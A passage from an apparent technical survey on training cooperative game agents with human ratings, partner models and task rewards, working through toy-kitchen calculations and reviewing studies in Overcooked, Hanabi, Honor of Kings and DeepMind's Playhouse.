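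If the partner collects with probability $p$, passing is worth $20+60p+4.5\lambda$. The partner model estimates $p$, and the $4.5\lambda$ term comes from the ratings, which measure what people like. At $\lambda=10$, passing is worth $65+60p$ and taking is worth 120, so passing is worth more only if $p$ is above 0.92.

A larger $\lambda$ makes the partner model matter less, by an amount that depends on whether the reward model accounts for the partner's response. The table shows how high $p$ must be for passing to be the better choice. In the last column, the reward model predicts only 1.5 when the partner leaves the soups on the counter.

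| $\lambda$ | Passing always gets 4.5 | Passing gets 1.5 if the partner leaves the soups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 0.92 | above 0.94 |
| 20 | above 0.50 | above 0.75 |
| 40 | any value | above 0.56 |

With the cruder reward model and $\lambda=40$, the agent passes soups even to a partner who never collects them.

A developer who knows how much partners value delivering can calculate $\lambda$. A partner who values each of four deliveries at 6 extra points gains 24 points from passing. The ratings differ by 2.5 units, so $\lambda$ should be 24/2.5 = 9.6. If the partner values each delivery at only 4 extra points, $\lambda$ should be 6.4, and the agent should keep taking the soups. Real partners can rarely say how many points a delivery is worth to them, so a developer may have to train agents with several values of $\lambda$ and ask people to choose between the agents.

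The choice of $\lambda$ also depends on the units of the rating reward. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on comparisons between a video-game agent's attempts at a task. Comparisons show which attempt is better but leave the size of the reward arbitrary, so the researchers rescaled the model's output to run from 0 to 1. If the rating reward in the toy kitchen is rescaled so that 2.0 becomes 0 and 4.5 becomes 1, passing wins only when $\lambda$ is above 20, even though people's preferences are the same.

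Raters may also give high ratings because the team delivered many soups. Adding those ratings to the task reward counts the soups twice and makes the agent favour speed more than the developer intended.

### Using ratings to guide learning

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways of adding human feedback to a task reward. The task was a game in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and the agent lost a point at every step until the car got out. The feedback came from two TAMER models, one trained by a typical trainer and the other by the best of 19 trainers.

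The SARSA learning algorithm keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The table shows how each method changed the total reward over 500 episodes, compared with SARSA at its best without feedback.

| Use of the predicted rating | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| Add it to the task reward, with a fading weight | Increase |
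| Give it to SARSA as an extra input | Decrease |
| Use it as the starting estimate of $Q$ | No consistent gain |
| Add it to $Q$ permanently | Increase |
| Offer the top-rated action as an extra choice | Increase with the best trainer's model, large decrease with the typical one |
| Add it to $Q$ only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Largest increase |
| Take the top-rated action with a fading probability | Second-largest increase |
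| Add changes in the best available rating to the task reward | Little effect |

These results are for low starting estimates of $Q$. Most methods helped less when the starting estimates were high. If estimates start too high, trying an action can only lower its estimate, so steering the agent toward good actions makes them look worse than the actions it hasn't tried.

Three of the four successful methods reduced the influence of the ratings by 2% after every episode. Fading the ratings suits the car task because the task reward fully defines success there, and the ratings only help the agent find a good policy sooner. In a shared task, the ratings may reflect wishes that the task reward leaves out. If $\lambda$ starts at 10 in the toy kitchen and falls by 2% an episode, it drops below 8 after 12 episodes, and the agent goes back to taking every soup even if the partner always collects.

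The last method in the table has a similar limitation. It adds changes in a score that depends only on the situation, and under standard conditions this cannot alter which policy is best. The method is useful for speeding up learning, but the developer of the toy kitchen wants the ratings to change the agent's final behaviour.

*BCR-DRL* (Hao, Nakisa and colleagues, 2024) automatically adjusted the weights of an agent's rewards while the agent trained with a cloned human in Overcooked. The agent received the task reward, a bonus for choosing rare actions, and a bonus based on how its choices would differ if the partner acted differently. The weights depended on recent scores and on how stable each reward was. In simulation, the agent earned about 20% more from deliveries than agents trained with earlier methods. Neither bonus came from ratings, so the result supports changing the weights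 to help an agent explore, but gives little evidence about how to weigh people's wishes.

### Ruling out actions people reject

The agent can also use ratings to rule out actions, which avoids having to choose $\lambda$. Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2018), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, tested this with two agents that took turns in a game of Tetris. Both agents tried to clear rows, but each also liked some pairs of neighbouring colours and disliked others. A simulated human judged each move's effectiveness and acceptability separately. Under one rule, a move was unacceptable if it left the team worse off overall in its colour preferences. A stricter rule rejected any move that harmed the other player.

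The agents learned to judge both how effective and how acceptable a move was. On each turn, an agent chose the move it predicted to be most effective among those it judged acceptable. By the last three of ten games, the agents cleared nearly as many rows as the rules allowed. When the researchers merged the two judgements into one signal, the agents cleared more rows but broke the rules about as often as agents trained only to be effective. This is a good reason to ask raters about effectiveness and acceptability separately. Separate answers also help the developer avoid counting deliveries twice.

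A veto rules out an action no matter how much worse the alternative is. If the developer forbade taking soups, the agent would pass them even to a partner who never collects them, and the team would earn 20 points. Alkoby and colleagues also assume that all teammates agree on what is acceptable, but the partners in the toy kitchen disagree.

### Keeping the agent close to human play

Neither model is reliable in situations that its data do not cover, and reinforcement learning can lead the agent into such situations. Developers can limit this by penalising actions that people would rarely take in the agent's place. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, did this in the card game Hanabi. Their agent chooses

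$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\big[Q(s,a')+\beta\ln\pi_{BC}(a'\mid s)\big]$$

where $\pi_{BC}$ is a clone trained on about 235,000 online games and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They used $\beta=0.1$. If people choose one move 100 times less often than another, the rarer move must then be worth 0.46 points more for the agent to choose it, since $0.1\ln 100\approx0.46$.

With $\beta=0$, the agent plays the best response to its partner model. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), a study of the board game Diplomacy, describes the other extreme, in which the penalty outweighs everything else and the agent only imitates people.

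The penalty is meant to stop the agent from exploiting the clone's errors. An agent trained without the penalty averaged 23.2 points with the clone, while the clone averaged only 19.7 with a copy of itself. Hu, Wu and colleagues saw this as a possible sign that the agent was exploiting the clone's errors.

They then compared this agent with their full method, which combined the penalty with a better partner model and a search for good moves during play. With 56 people of mixed skill, the full method averaged 17.2 points and the simpler agent 16.7, too small a difference to be conclusive. Experts played both agents repeatedly. They averaged 22.2 points and had perfect games 32% of the time with the full method, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the simpler agent. Neither difference among experts quite reached statistical significance (p = 0.097 for points and 0.058 for perfect games),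 and the study could not show how much the penalty contributed.

In self-play driving simulations, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that agents with and without such a penalty drove about equally well. The agents with it stayed close to a cloned human driver, while the others moved steadily further from it during training. The same technique can improve the partner model. To build simulated Hanabi players, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) started with clones of human players and trained them further with a penalty for departing from human play.

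Abramson and colleagues instead kept their agent close to human play by continuing to train it on recordings of people in its role, using the cloning loss, while it learned from the rating reward. Both approaches can work against the ratings if people want the agent to do something that recorded players rarely did. Suppose only 10% of recorded players passed their soups. At $\lambda=10$ with a partner who always collects, passing is worth 125 and taking is worth 120. With the penalty from Hanabi, taking scores higher than passing once $\beta$ exceeds $5/\ln 9\approx2.3$.

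### When the agent never tries what people like

A rating reward can only reinforce behaviour that the agent sometimes shows. Jelley and colleagues faced this problem in the console game *Bleeding Edge*, where an agent had to run to one of three launch pads. They first trained the agent to imitate recorded players, then trained it further on 300 successful runs, after which it reached one of the pads 89% of the time. A program then ranked the agent's runs, placing those that ended at a chosen pad above the others. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the agent.

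The agent learned to run consistently to the left pad. When the program preferred the right pad, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. The agent started half the episodes on the right-hand side and almost never went to the right pad from there, so it had few successes to learn from. The researchers solved this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of its earlier runs that the reward model scored highest.

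In the toy kitchen, an agent that has only taken soups has the same problem. Its developer could start with recordings of people who passed soups, or train the agent to imitate its highest-rated episodes before using the rating reward.

### Learning from comparisons in a team

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, studied agents that learn from comparisons while sharing a task with the person who makes them. They adapted cooperative inverse reinforcement learning so that the robot can ask which of two clips of joint behaviour the person prefers. Formally, their game is

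$$M=\big(S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,R_\theta,\gamma,\mathcal H_\Pi,\mathcal H_B\big)$$

The first five items are the usual parts of a cooperative Markov game, except that only the person knows the reward $R_\theta$. The last two are new. Human flexibility, $\mathcal H_\Pi$, is the number of policies the person is willing to follow. Access to the human policy, $\mathcal H_B=Q/N$, is the share of the $N$ training episodes in which the robot can obtain the person's actual moves.

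In the easiest case, the person follows one policy and the robot has full access to it. Bhambri and colleagues call this specified orchestration and treat it as a rough upper limit on performance. The robot receives no separate task reward, because the comparisons are meant to cover both the task and the person's preferences. This avoids choosing $\lambda$, but the robot must use comparisons to learn even things the developer could have stated directly, such as that each soup earns 20 points.

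The experiments used three existing algorithms for learning from comparisons. Each regularly collected new comparisons, refitted a Bradley-Terry reward model, and recalculated the reward for all stored experience. In a driving task, the agent's car had to overtake the human's car in the lane the human preferred. In the other tasks, the two players controlled different joints of one simulated robot, such as the left and right legs of a walker. The algorithms could use at most 800 comparisons in the driving tasks and 1,400 in the robot tasks.

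Returns were highest when the robot trained with one human policy and had full access to it. They fell when the human switched between three policies from one episode to the next, especially in a running task where the players had to cooperate to move at all. When the robot had no access to the human policy, the algorithms replaced the human's moves with random ones, and returns fell substantially in all three driving tasks and the running task with every algorithm tested. When the robot had access for only the first 50% of training in the driving tasks and the first 10% in the running task, returns dropped sharply as soon as the random moves began.

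In these experiments, all the labels came from simulated judges, which added up the true reward in each clip and always chose the clip with the higher total. The human's moves were also simulated, using a policy that had learned to control both players at once, so they fitted perfectly with what an ideal partner would do. Real people are less consistent, both as partners and as judges.

Random moves harm training in two ways. The agent learns to work with someone who acts at random, and the judge compares clips of teamwork that no sensible partner would produce. The experiments do not show how much each problem contributed. In the toy kitchen, a random partner might collect half the soups passed to it. At $\lambda=10$, passing would then be worth 95 and taking would be worth 120, so the agent would learn to take the soups even if the real partner always collects what it is passed.

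A cloned partner should do better than random moves, but Bhambri and colleagues left that test to future work. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides some evidence that predicting the partner helps. It tested three versions of an Overcooked agent with people. The version that predicted the partner's behaviour and explicitly used the prediction to choose its actions had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and the version without predictions had the lowest. An agent that expects the person to deliver a finished soup, for example, can fetch onions for the next one. None of the three versions learned from ratings.

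### Twenty people in a kitchen

Bhambri and colleagues also had 20 people cook in a modified Overcooked kitchen with a helper agent. In the adaptive condition, people chose their own actions and had to respond to what the helper did. In the rigid condition, they received a plan, and the screen highlighted its next action.

In the adaptive condition, the helper's strategy involved a passing station where people could pick up a bowl. Six of the 20 participants did so, and two of them completed the task. The paper reports that all ten participants who ignored the helper's strategy and took a bowl from their own dispenser completed it, but doesn't explain what the other four did. In the rigid condition, everyone completed the task.

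People took 93 seconds on average from first to last action in the adaptive condition and 46 in the rigid one. Whole sessions also took longer in the adaptive condition, though the paper gives the times as 121 and 76 seconds in the text and 112 and 81 in a table. Average frustration with deciding what to do next was 2.8 on a five-point scale in the adaptive condition and 2.2 in the rigid one.

The paper takes these results to show that adapting to an agent is demanding, but people in the rigid condition also had instructions for every move, which would make most tasks easier. The study also did not train an agent on the participants' judgements, so it doesn't test whether learning from ratings works.

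It does illustrate why a developer should measure how people respond to help. If partners in the toy kitchen collected passed soups as rarely as these participants used the passing station, $p$ would be 0.3. Passing would then earn the team 38 points, and its combined value at $\lambda=10$ would be 83, well below the 120 for taking.

### Refitting both models as the agent changes

Even a partner model based on real people can give the wrong $p$ if those people were playing with someone other than the agent. Suppose the developer clones a partner from recordings of two people cooking together. In those recordings, people left a soup on the counter only when the other player was ready for it, so the other player collected 95% of the soups. The ratings come from sessions with an early agent that occasionally passed a soup, and its partners rated those passes 4.5.

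At $\lambda=10$, passing is worth 122 under these two models, so the new agent learns to pass every soup. Real partners are often busy when a soup arrives, and they collect only 60% of the soups passed to them. The team then scores 56, but it would have scored 100 if the agent had taken the soups itself. People who find the counter full of soup may also stop rating passes at 4.5.

Refitting only one of the two models leaves part of the error. If only the reward model is refitted, the agent still trains with the old clone, which collects almost everything, so the agent rarely encounters the situations that people rated badly. Refitting only the clone makes soups pile up in the simulation, but the old reward model was not trained on ratings of a full counter.

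This is why step 6 collects actions and ratings from the same sessions. The refitted partner model might show that people collect soups when standing near the counter, and the agent could then learn to pass only then. Before retraining, the developer can also check how well the old models predict the new actions and ratings, to see which model has gone wrong.

Abramson and colleagues refitted their reward model in this way for one task, building towers on request. They point out that a reward model is only useful for behaviour close to what raters have seen. In the first round, they collected 55,000 episodes with the cloned agent, had people mark them, and trained a new agent with the resulting reward model. They then collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent, added the new marks to the old ones, and trained again. Each round produced a better agent. But the human side of the training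 episodes still came from recordings, so the experiment did not test refitting a partner model.

If raters have become more demanding, combining old and new ratings mixes different standards. Old recordings have a similar problem, since they show how people treated an agent that behaved differently. Giving recent sessions more weight reduces both problems, but each fit then relies on less data.

Refitting can also change how much weight a given $\lambda$ gives to people's ratings. Suppose the first reward model rescales predicted ratings of 2.0 for taking and 4.5 for passing to 0 and 1. Passing then earns more reward than taking when $\lambda$ is above 20, provided the partner always collects. If a later round includes episodes rated from 1.0 to 5.0 and the developer rescales that wider range to 0–1, the gap between taking and passing shrinks from 1 to 0.625, and $\lambda$ must be above 32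 for passing to earn more. An agent trained with $\lambda=25$ would switch back to taking every soup, although people like passing as much as before.

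## Crediting the agent only for what it adds

A skilled partner makes almost any agent look good. Suppose an expert cook delivers four soups with a new agent and rates the session 4.6 out of 5, but would have delivered four with the old agent and rated that session 4.5. A beginner delivers two soups with the new agent and rates the session 3.5, but would have delivered none with the old agent and rated that session 2.0. The new agent helped the beginner far more, yet it earns a higher reward in the expert's session. If the agent stood idle for half of the expert's session, the training algorithm reinforces the idling along with the agent's other actions.

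Over enough episodes this error averages out, because idling does no better than other behaviour when the partner succeeds regardless. But a real algorithm learns from a limited number of episodes, in which the partner's successes and failures can hide the effect of the agent's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues had this problem when they first trained their Minecraft building assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a shared reward of +1 for every correct block change by either player and −1 for every wrong one. The assistant's early guesses about the design were mostly wrong, and the resulting penalties were the clearest pattern in a very noisy reward, so it learned to build at most about 2% of the house.

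Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes the noise that the partner's actions add to the reward, but the assistant still built only 3.5% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could also be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. In the toy kitchen, an agent rewarded only for its own deliveries would never pass a soup.

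### Subtracting what the partner achieved before

Gao and colleagues keep the partner's results in the reward but compare them with what the partner achieves alongside the old agent. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, starts with this old agent, $\pi_0$, which already does the task well. The partner has a separate reward for progress toward personal goals, and the partner's return, $G^H$, is the discounted sum of that reward from the current step onward.

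In the first stage, the old agent plays many episodes with a partner model, and a neural network learns to predict the partner's return from each situation:

$$V_0(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0,\pi_H}\big[G^H_t\mid s_t=s\big]$$

The second stage freezes this network and trains a copy of the agent, with policy $\pi_\theta$. The human gain of an action is the partner's expected return after the action, minus the baseline:

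$$\Delta(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\pi_H}\big[G^H_t\mid s_t=s,a_t=a\big]-V_0(s)$$

Another network estimates $\hat\Delta(s)$, the average gain among actions that help the partner. It learns only from samples in which the gain is positive. Subtracting its estimate gives the advantage that the partner's goals contribute:

$$\hat A_H(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\hat\Delta(s)$$

The algorithm then adds $\alpha\hat A_H$ to the agent's ordinary advantage for the task reward, where $\alpha$ weights this term as $\lambda$ weights a rating reward.

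In this example, the baseline is 10 and the agent currently picks each of four actions equally often. Only two actions have positive gains, 4 and 2, so the average positive gain is 3. The last column shows the more common calculation, which subtracts the average return under the agent's current policy, here 10.75.

| Partner's return | Gain over the old agent | Gain minus average positive gain | Return minus current average |
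|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 12 | 2 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −3 | −6 | −3.75 |

If the algorithm used the raw return, it would reinforce every action it tried, including the one that leaves the partner worse off. With human gain, it reinforces only the best action. An action that makes no difference to the partner gets −3, and even the action with a gain of 2 gets −1, because a better one is available.

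However, the gaps between the actions are the same in every column, with the best action leading the next by 2. Both terms that the method subtracts depend only on the situation, and by a standard result about policy gradients, subtracting such a term does not change the average update. In the example, the average update depends on how far each action lies above the mean of its column. The best action lies 3.25 above the mean for both raw returns (14 − 10.75) and human-gain advantages (1 − (−2.25)).

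In exact training, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain favours the same policies as adding the partner's reward. Any benefit must come from training in practice, where samples are limited, networks are imperfect and PPO limits the size of each update. Excluding unhelpful actions from the policy update would change the average, but the published algorithm excludes them only when it trains the gain network.

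That network also counts luck as help, because it learns from the results of single episodes. Suppose a partner's return is 15 half the time and 5 the other half, whatever the agent does. The baseline is 10, so the lucky episodes show a gain of 5, and the network learns to predict a gain that no action can produce.

The baseline credits the agent for improving on its predecessor, even if the agent has only stopped a bad habit. If the old agent took every soup, a new agent that stands still can produce a gain. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a different baseline for two language models that solve problems together. One model, the Thinker, gets credit for how much the joint answer improves on the answer its teammate, the Solver, produces alone. A developer could similarly measure what a person achieves alone, though not in Forced Coordination,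 which needs two cooks.

### Tests in *Honor of Kings*

In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five try to destroy the crystal in each other's base. Gao and colleagues first asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals they cared about. A high MVP score, which reflects a player's individual performance, got more votes than winning. The players also wanted to take part in more of the team's fights, get more highlights, such as double kills, and collect more resources.

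The researchers turned these four personal goals into a reward by counting events in the game. For example, the partner earned 1 point for a kill or an assist, lost 1 for dying, and earned 2 for a highlight. Players rated the agents only after training, as part of the evaluation, so no ratings went into this reward.

The old agent, Wukong, had learned only to win and played about as well as the top 1% of players. The partner model, trained by supervised learning, was equally strong. The new agent played half of its training games with this model and half only with other agents, because training only with the partner model had weakened its ability to win. The first stage took 12 hours and the second took 40, on 288 graphics processors.

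Gao and colleagues also trained a comparison agent by simply adding the partner's reward to the task reward, with the same weight, $\alpha=2$. In 10,000 simulated games per agent, both new agents helped the human model reach all four personal goals better than Wukong did, and the human-gain agent did best on most of them. The human-gain agent's win rate fell slightly, while the comparison agent's fell sharply. The comparison agent also followed the human model around for entire games.

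Gao and colleagues say the comparison agent followed its partner because it got credit for the partner's reward even when it wasn't helping. But the agent did improve the partner's results, so some of its following must have been useful. A weight of 2 may simply have been too high for it. The human-gain agent also won less often at higher weights, and the study reports no results for the comparison agent at a lower weight.

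The 30 players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%, then played 20 games each. In each game, they played alongside four copies of either Wukong or the human-gain agent, without knowing which. The researchers left out the comparison agent because it won so rarely. The table shows average results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Top 1%, old agent | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, old agent | Top 30%, new agent |
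|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating of the gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall rating of the agents | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With the new agent, the weaker players did better on all four personal goals than the stronger players did with the old agent, Wukong. Both groups preferred the new agent even though they won less often with it and each win added $2 to the $5 they earned per game. If each group split its 300 games evenly between the agents, the stronger players won 78 games with Wukong and 70 with the new agent. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the simulated games make a small real drop more likely.

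The large difference in ratings is good evidence that people enjoy playing with an agent that helps them reach goals they have named. The instructions may have exaggerated the difference, however, because they told every player that the agents would assist with their individual goals, which Wukong had never learned to do. Players may have rated Wukong lower for not giving the promised help. The tests with people also can't show that subtracting the baseline caused the difference, because Wukong was the only agent used for comparison.

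In one of the recorded games, for example, Wukong competed with a player for a monster and took it, while the new agent left it for the player. Developers may want the agent to stop making such concessions when the team is losing. Gao and colleagues tested a version that helps with personal goals only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a threshold. Raising the threshold increased the win rate but worsened the partner's personal results.

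### Using ratings in place of game goals

Gao and colleagues mention that a reward model trained on human feedback could supply the partner's reward, but didn't test this. In principle the change is small. The developer runs the old agent with the partner model, scores the episodes with the reward model, and uses the average predicted rating as the baseline. The new agent's gain would be 0.1 for the expert cook and 1.5 for the beginner.

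Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, did something similar with language models. For each prompt, they had the original model write several answers, and they subtracted the average reward model score for those answers from the score for the answer of the model being trained. GPT-4 then compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary PPO, and three people decided the cases where GPT-4 declared a tie or contradicted itself. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the new method won 32% of comparisons and lost 15%, with the rest tied. On another safety dataset, it won 37% and lost 31%. These results suggest that subtracting a baseline can help in practice even though it leaves the average update unchanged. But a language model writes its answer alone, so no partner's skill affected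 the scores.

When people rate a shared task, it may be unclear whether they are judging the agent or the team. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that an agent may play better in the episode that the judge rates worse overall. They therefore train on judgements of each agent as well as the whole team. *DPM* also adds language models' comparisons of individual agents' contributions.

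Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*, simulated five boats defending an island and had a program label either the whole team or each boat as good or poor. When the labels depended on whether boats dangerously crossed each other's paths, a reward model predicted preferences with 99.3% accuracy from individual labels and 80.6% from team labels. When the labels depended only on whether boats stayed inside a circle, accuracy was 99.9% with both kinds. Judging agents separately helped most when the fault lay in how they interacted, as it often does in a kitchen.

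Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, gave every agent its own judge, trained a reward model for each, and added the models together. The agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Simple rules served as the judges, and all the teammates in these studies were AI agents. Human judges may find it harder to separate one player's contribution from another's.

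Partners may find it especially hard to judge what an agent adds, since they helped produce the result. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people claim more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures. If a new agent makes success more common, its partners may take some of the credit themselves, and their ratings will then understate the gain.

Rising standards can hide a gain in the same way. People who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog rated the same path differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. If partners gave the old agent a 4 last year and give a better agent a 4 now because they expect more, the calculated gain is zero. To avoid this, the developer can have the same people play with both agents in random order, as the *Honor of Kings* players did, and calculate the gain only from those ratings.

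No published experiment appears to have trained an agent in this way on ratings from people who share its task. Laidlaw and colleagues considered comparing their assistant with one trained on human feedback, but decided against it. Standard methods assume a single agent and would ask people to compare individual actions. Usually, more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how anyone could judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

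## Whether training on ratings improved cooperation in experiments

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind, 2022) is still the closest large test of whether people's judgements make an agent a better partner. In the study, observers marked moments in recorded episodes. The main agent had 71 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

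### The Playhouse study

The study took place in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and toys. One player, the setter, asks the other, the solver, to do something or answer a question. For example, the setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit or the colour of a chest.

Abramson and colleagues first recorded pairs of people in these roles and trained an agent to imitate the solvers. People then acted as setters for this agent. In some sessions a second person watched, took over the controls when the agent was failing, and handed them back once the job was done. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes of all these kinds. The episodes total about 30,000 hours of play, at five minutes each.

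The team trained a reward model on the marks by comparing earlier and later moments of each episode, then used reinforcement learning to improve the cloned agent. The team replayed recorded episodes instead of using a live partner. The agent started in the same room as in the recording, and the setter moved and spoke exactly as before, but the agent could act differently.

Replay gives the agent real human requests without a partner model, but a replayed setter cannot react. If the agent asks which of two balls to fetch, it gets no answer, and the next request comes at the recorded moment whether or not the agent has finished. The agent also practises only with requests people have already made. In the toy kitchen, a replayed partner would come to the counter at the moment the earlier agent passed a soup, even if the new agent was still holding one.

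People tested the agents by making live requests, about 3.5 per five-minute episode, and reporting whether the agent succeeded. The agent trained on ratings succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the cloned agent, and finished sooner. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

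A harder test used 162 situations from sessions in which setters tried to think of requests the agent would struggle with. Each agent continued each situation ten times, and people judged the results. The agent trained on ratings again did significantly better than the cloned agent, and it also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

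Longer training does not explain these gains. On one task, putting an object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates of imitation training, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate.

Practice is a more plausible alternative explanation, since the cloned agent never learned by trial and error. The team also trained agents by reinforcement learning on programmed rewards for six kinds of task, such as lifting and counting. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people made their own requests, so practice without ratings was not enough. The comparison is not quite fair, because these agents had practised only six kinds of request in artificial wording. A fair comparison would need a programmed reward for anything a person might ask, and the team collected ratings because such a reward is difficult to write.

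The benefit does not seem to depend on one particular way of converting the marks into rewards. An agent whose reward model predicted the marks themselves did worse than the main agent but still better than an agent trained by imitation alone.

In the two-round tower experiment, the second agent outperformed people on the tower-building test. Its reward model was trained on more than twice as many episodes as the first agent's, so the improvement between rounds may come from more marks or from marks on a better agent's behaviour.

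The study is good evidence that ratings, together with practice, improve an agent that has only imitated people. It does not show what ratings add to an agent that already has a partner model and a task reward. The Playhouse gives no points, so the ratings had to define success. In Overcooked-AI, deliveries already define success, so ratings can add only what the points leave out. The team told raters to mark whether the solver was getting closer to completing the request, not whether the setter was enjoying the session.

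An experiment in the appendix comes closer to combining ratings with a partner model. The team cloned setters as well as solvers, and had the cloned setters make requests in simulation while the reward model supplied the reward. The resulting agent did as well as the agent trained on replay, both with live people and on a set of easier situations, but significantly worse on the 162 hard ones. Perhaps the cloned setters rarely made difficult requests, so the agent had little practice with them.

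That comparison measures the effect of replacing a replayed partner with a cloned one, since both agents learned from ratings. The team did not train an agent with cloned setters and no ratings. Such an agent would have had nothing to maximise without a task reward.

### Human feedback for teams of AI agents

Two other experiments kept a task reward and added human feedback to it, but their teams consisted entirely of AI agents. Also in 2022, Verma and Acar, in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, trained two agents in a game called Space Cannons. Two guns at the bottom of the screen shoot at descending spaceships, and a ship takes 160 hits to destroy, so one gun can hardly manage it alone. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the shares of the hits that the two agents landed, agent $i$ earns

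$$r_i=20\,c_i\,\big(1-|c_1-c_2|\big)$$

When two agents each land half the hits, they earn 10 points each. If one lands three quarters of the hits, it earns 7.5 points and the other earns 2.5, so the total falls from 20 to 10.

A volunteer watched the agents and pressed a key whenever they seemed to be cooperating, which added 1 point to the reward at that moment. The researchers slowed the game so the volunteer could keep up. They saved the agents after every ten games of feedback, up to 60, and trained each saved pair without feedback until it had played 150 games. Pairs with 10 or 20 games of feedback did about as well as a pair with none. Feedback helped from 30 games on, and 60 games of it led to almost twice the average reward.

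Recorded play helped less. The agents learned from a mixture of their own games and recordings of two people playing without talking to each other. An equal mixture gave a modest improvement, but agents that learned only from the recordings never learned to cooperate. Verma and Acar suggest that expert play covered too few of the situations the agents got into.

The researchers did not combine feedback and recordings, and they name this as a next step. The experiment was also small. One volunteer gave all the feedback, and the saved pairs appear to branch from a single training run, so one lucky run could make several of them look good. The key presses rewarded cooperation, which the game's own reward already favours. This could help the agents learn sooner, but it gave them no information about wishes that the game's reward leaves out.

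*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used written comments instead of key presses. In a game based on *Overcooked*, three agents had to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad for 200 points. Training paused after every 5,000 games, at most five times, while a person watched videos of the agents and wrote a comment.

The language model GPT-4o then identified which agent each comment concerned and turned the comment into a reward by filling in a template. For example, a comment that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion became a penalty equal to the chef's distance from the onion. Each agent's total reward was a weighted sum of the task reward and the rewards from comments. The algorithm raised a comment's weight if the task score improved after the comment and lowered it otherwise. Older comments gradually lost weight.

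The agents trained with comments outperformed agents trained by standard methods without them in all three kitchens and for both salad recipes. The table shows average scores for a three-ingredient salad in a kitchen with a dividing wall.

| How the agents received comments | Average score |
|---|---|
| Several rounds, interpreted by GPT-4o, with adjusted weights | 102.7 |
| Interpreted by GPT-4o, without adjusted weights | 68.7 |
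| Converted directly into rewards | 45.3 |
| One round at the start of training | 43.1 |

Agents trained with the same learning algorithm but no comments scored 27.4 by the end of training. The paper compares this with a score of 164.8 for the full method after less than half the training. The table instead gives the full method 102.7, which is still much higher than 27.4.

The comments contained more information than ratings usually do. Three cooks can learn from a thumbs down that something is wrong, but a comment can specify who should fetch the onion. Comments without such details were much less useful. When the researchers supplied false praise at every round, saying there was nothing to improve, the agents ended up performing slightly worse than those trained without comments. Comments from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, were often as vague as "improve coordination" and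 helped little.

The rule for adjusting weights protects the agents from bad advice, but it also filters out wishes that would lower the score. Suppose a partner in the toy kitchen comments that they would like to deliver the soups. If an agent that follows this comment earns the team 80 points instead of 100, the algorithm would lower the comment's weight. Wang and colleagues show that people can teach agents how to score, which is valuable when the agents are scoring poorly. But no person played with the finished agents, and the method would work against a partner who knowingly prefers a lower score.

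### Language models as partners and judges

Developers of conversational assistants also train them with simulated partners. Here the partner is a user who wants help, and the agent's actions are its replies. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to help users with documents, code and mathematics problems. Each user had a goal that was hidden from the assistant.

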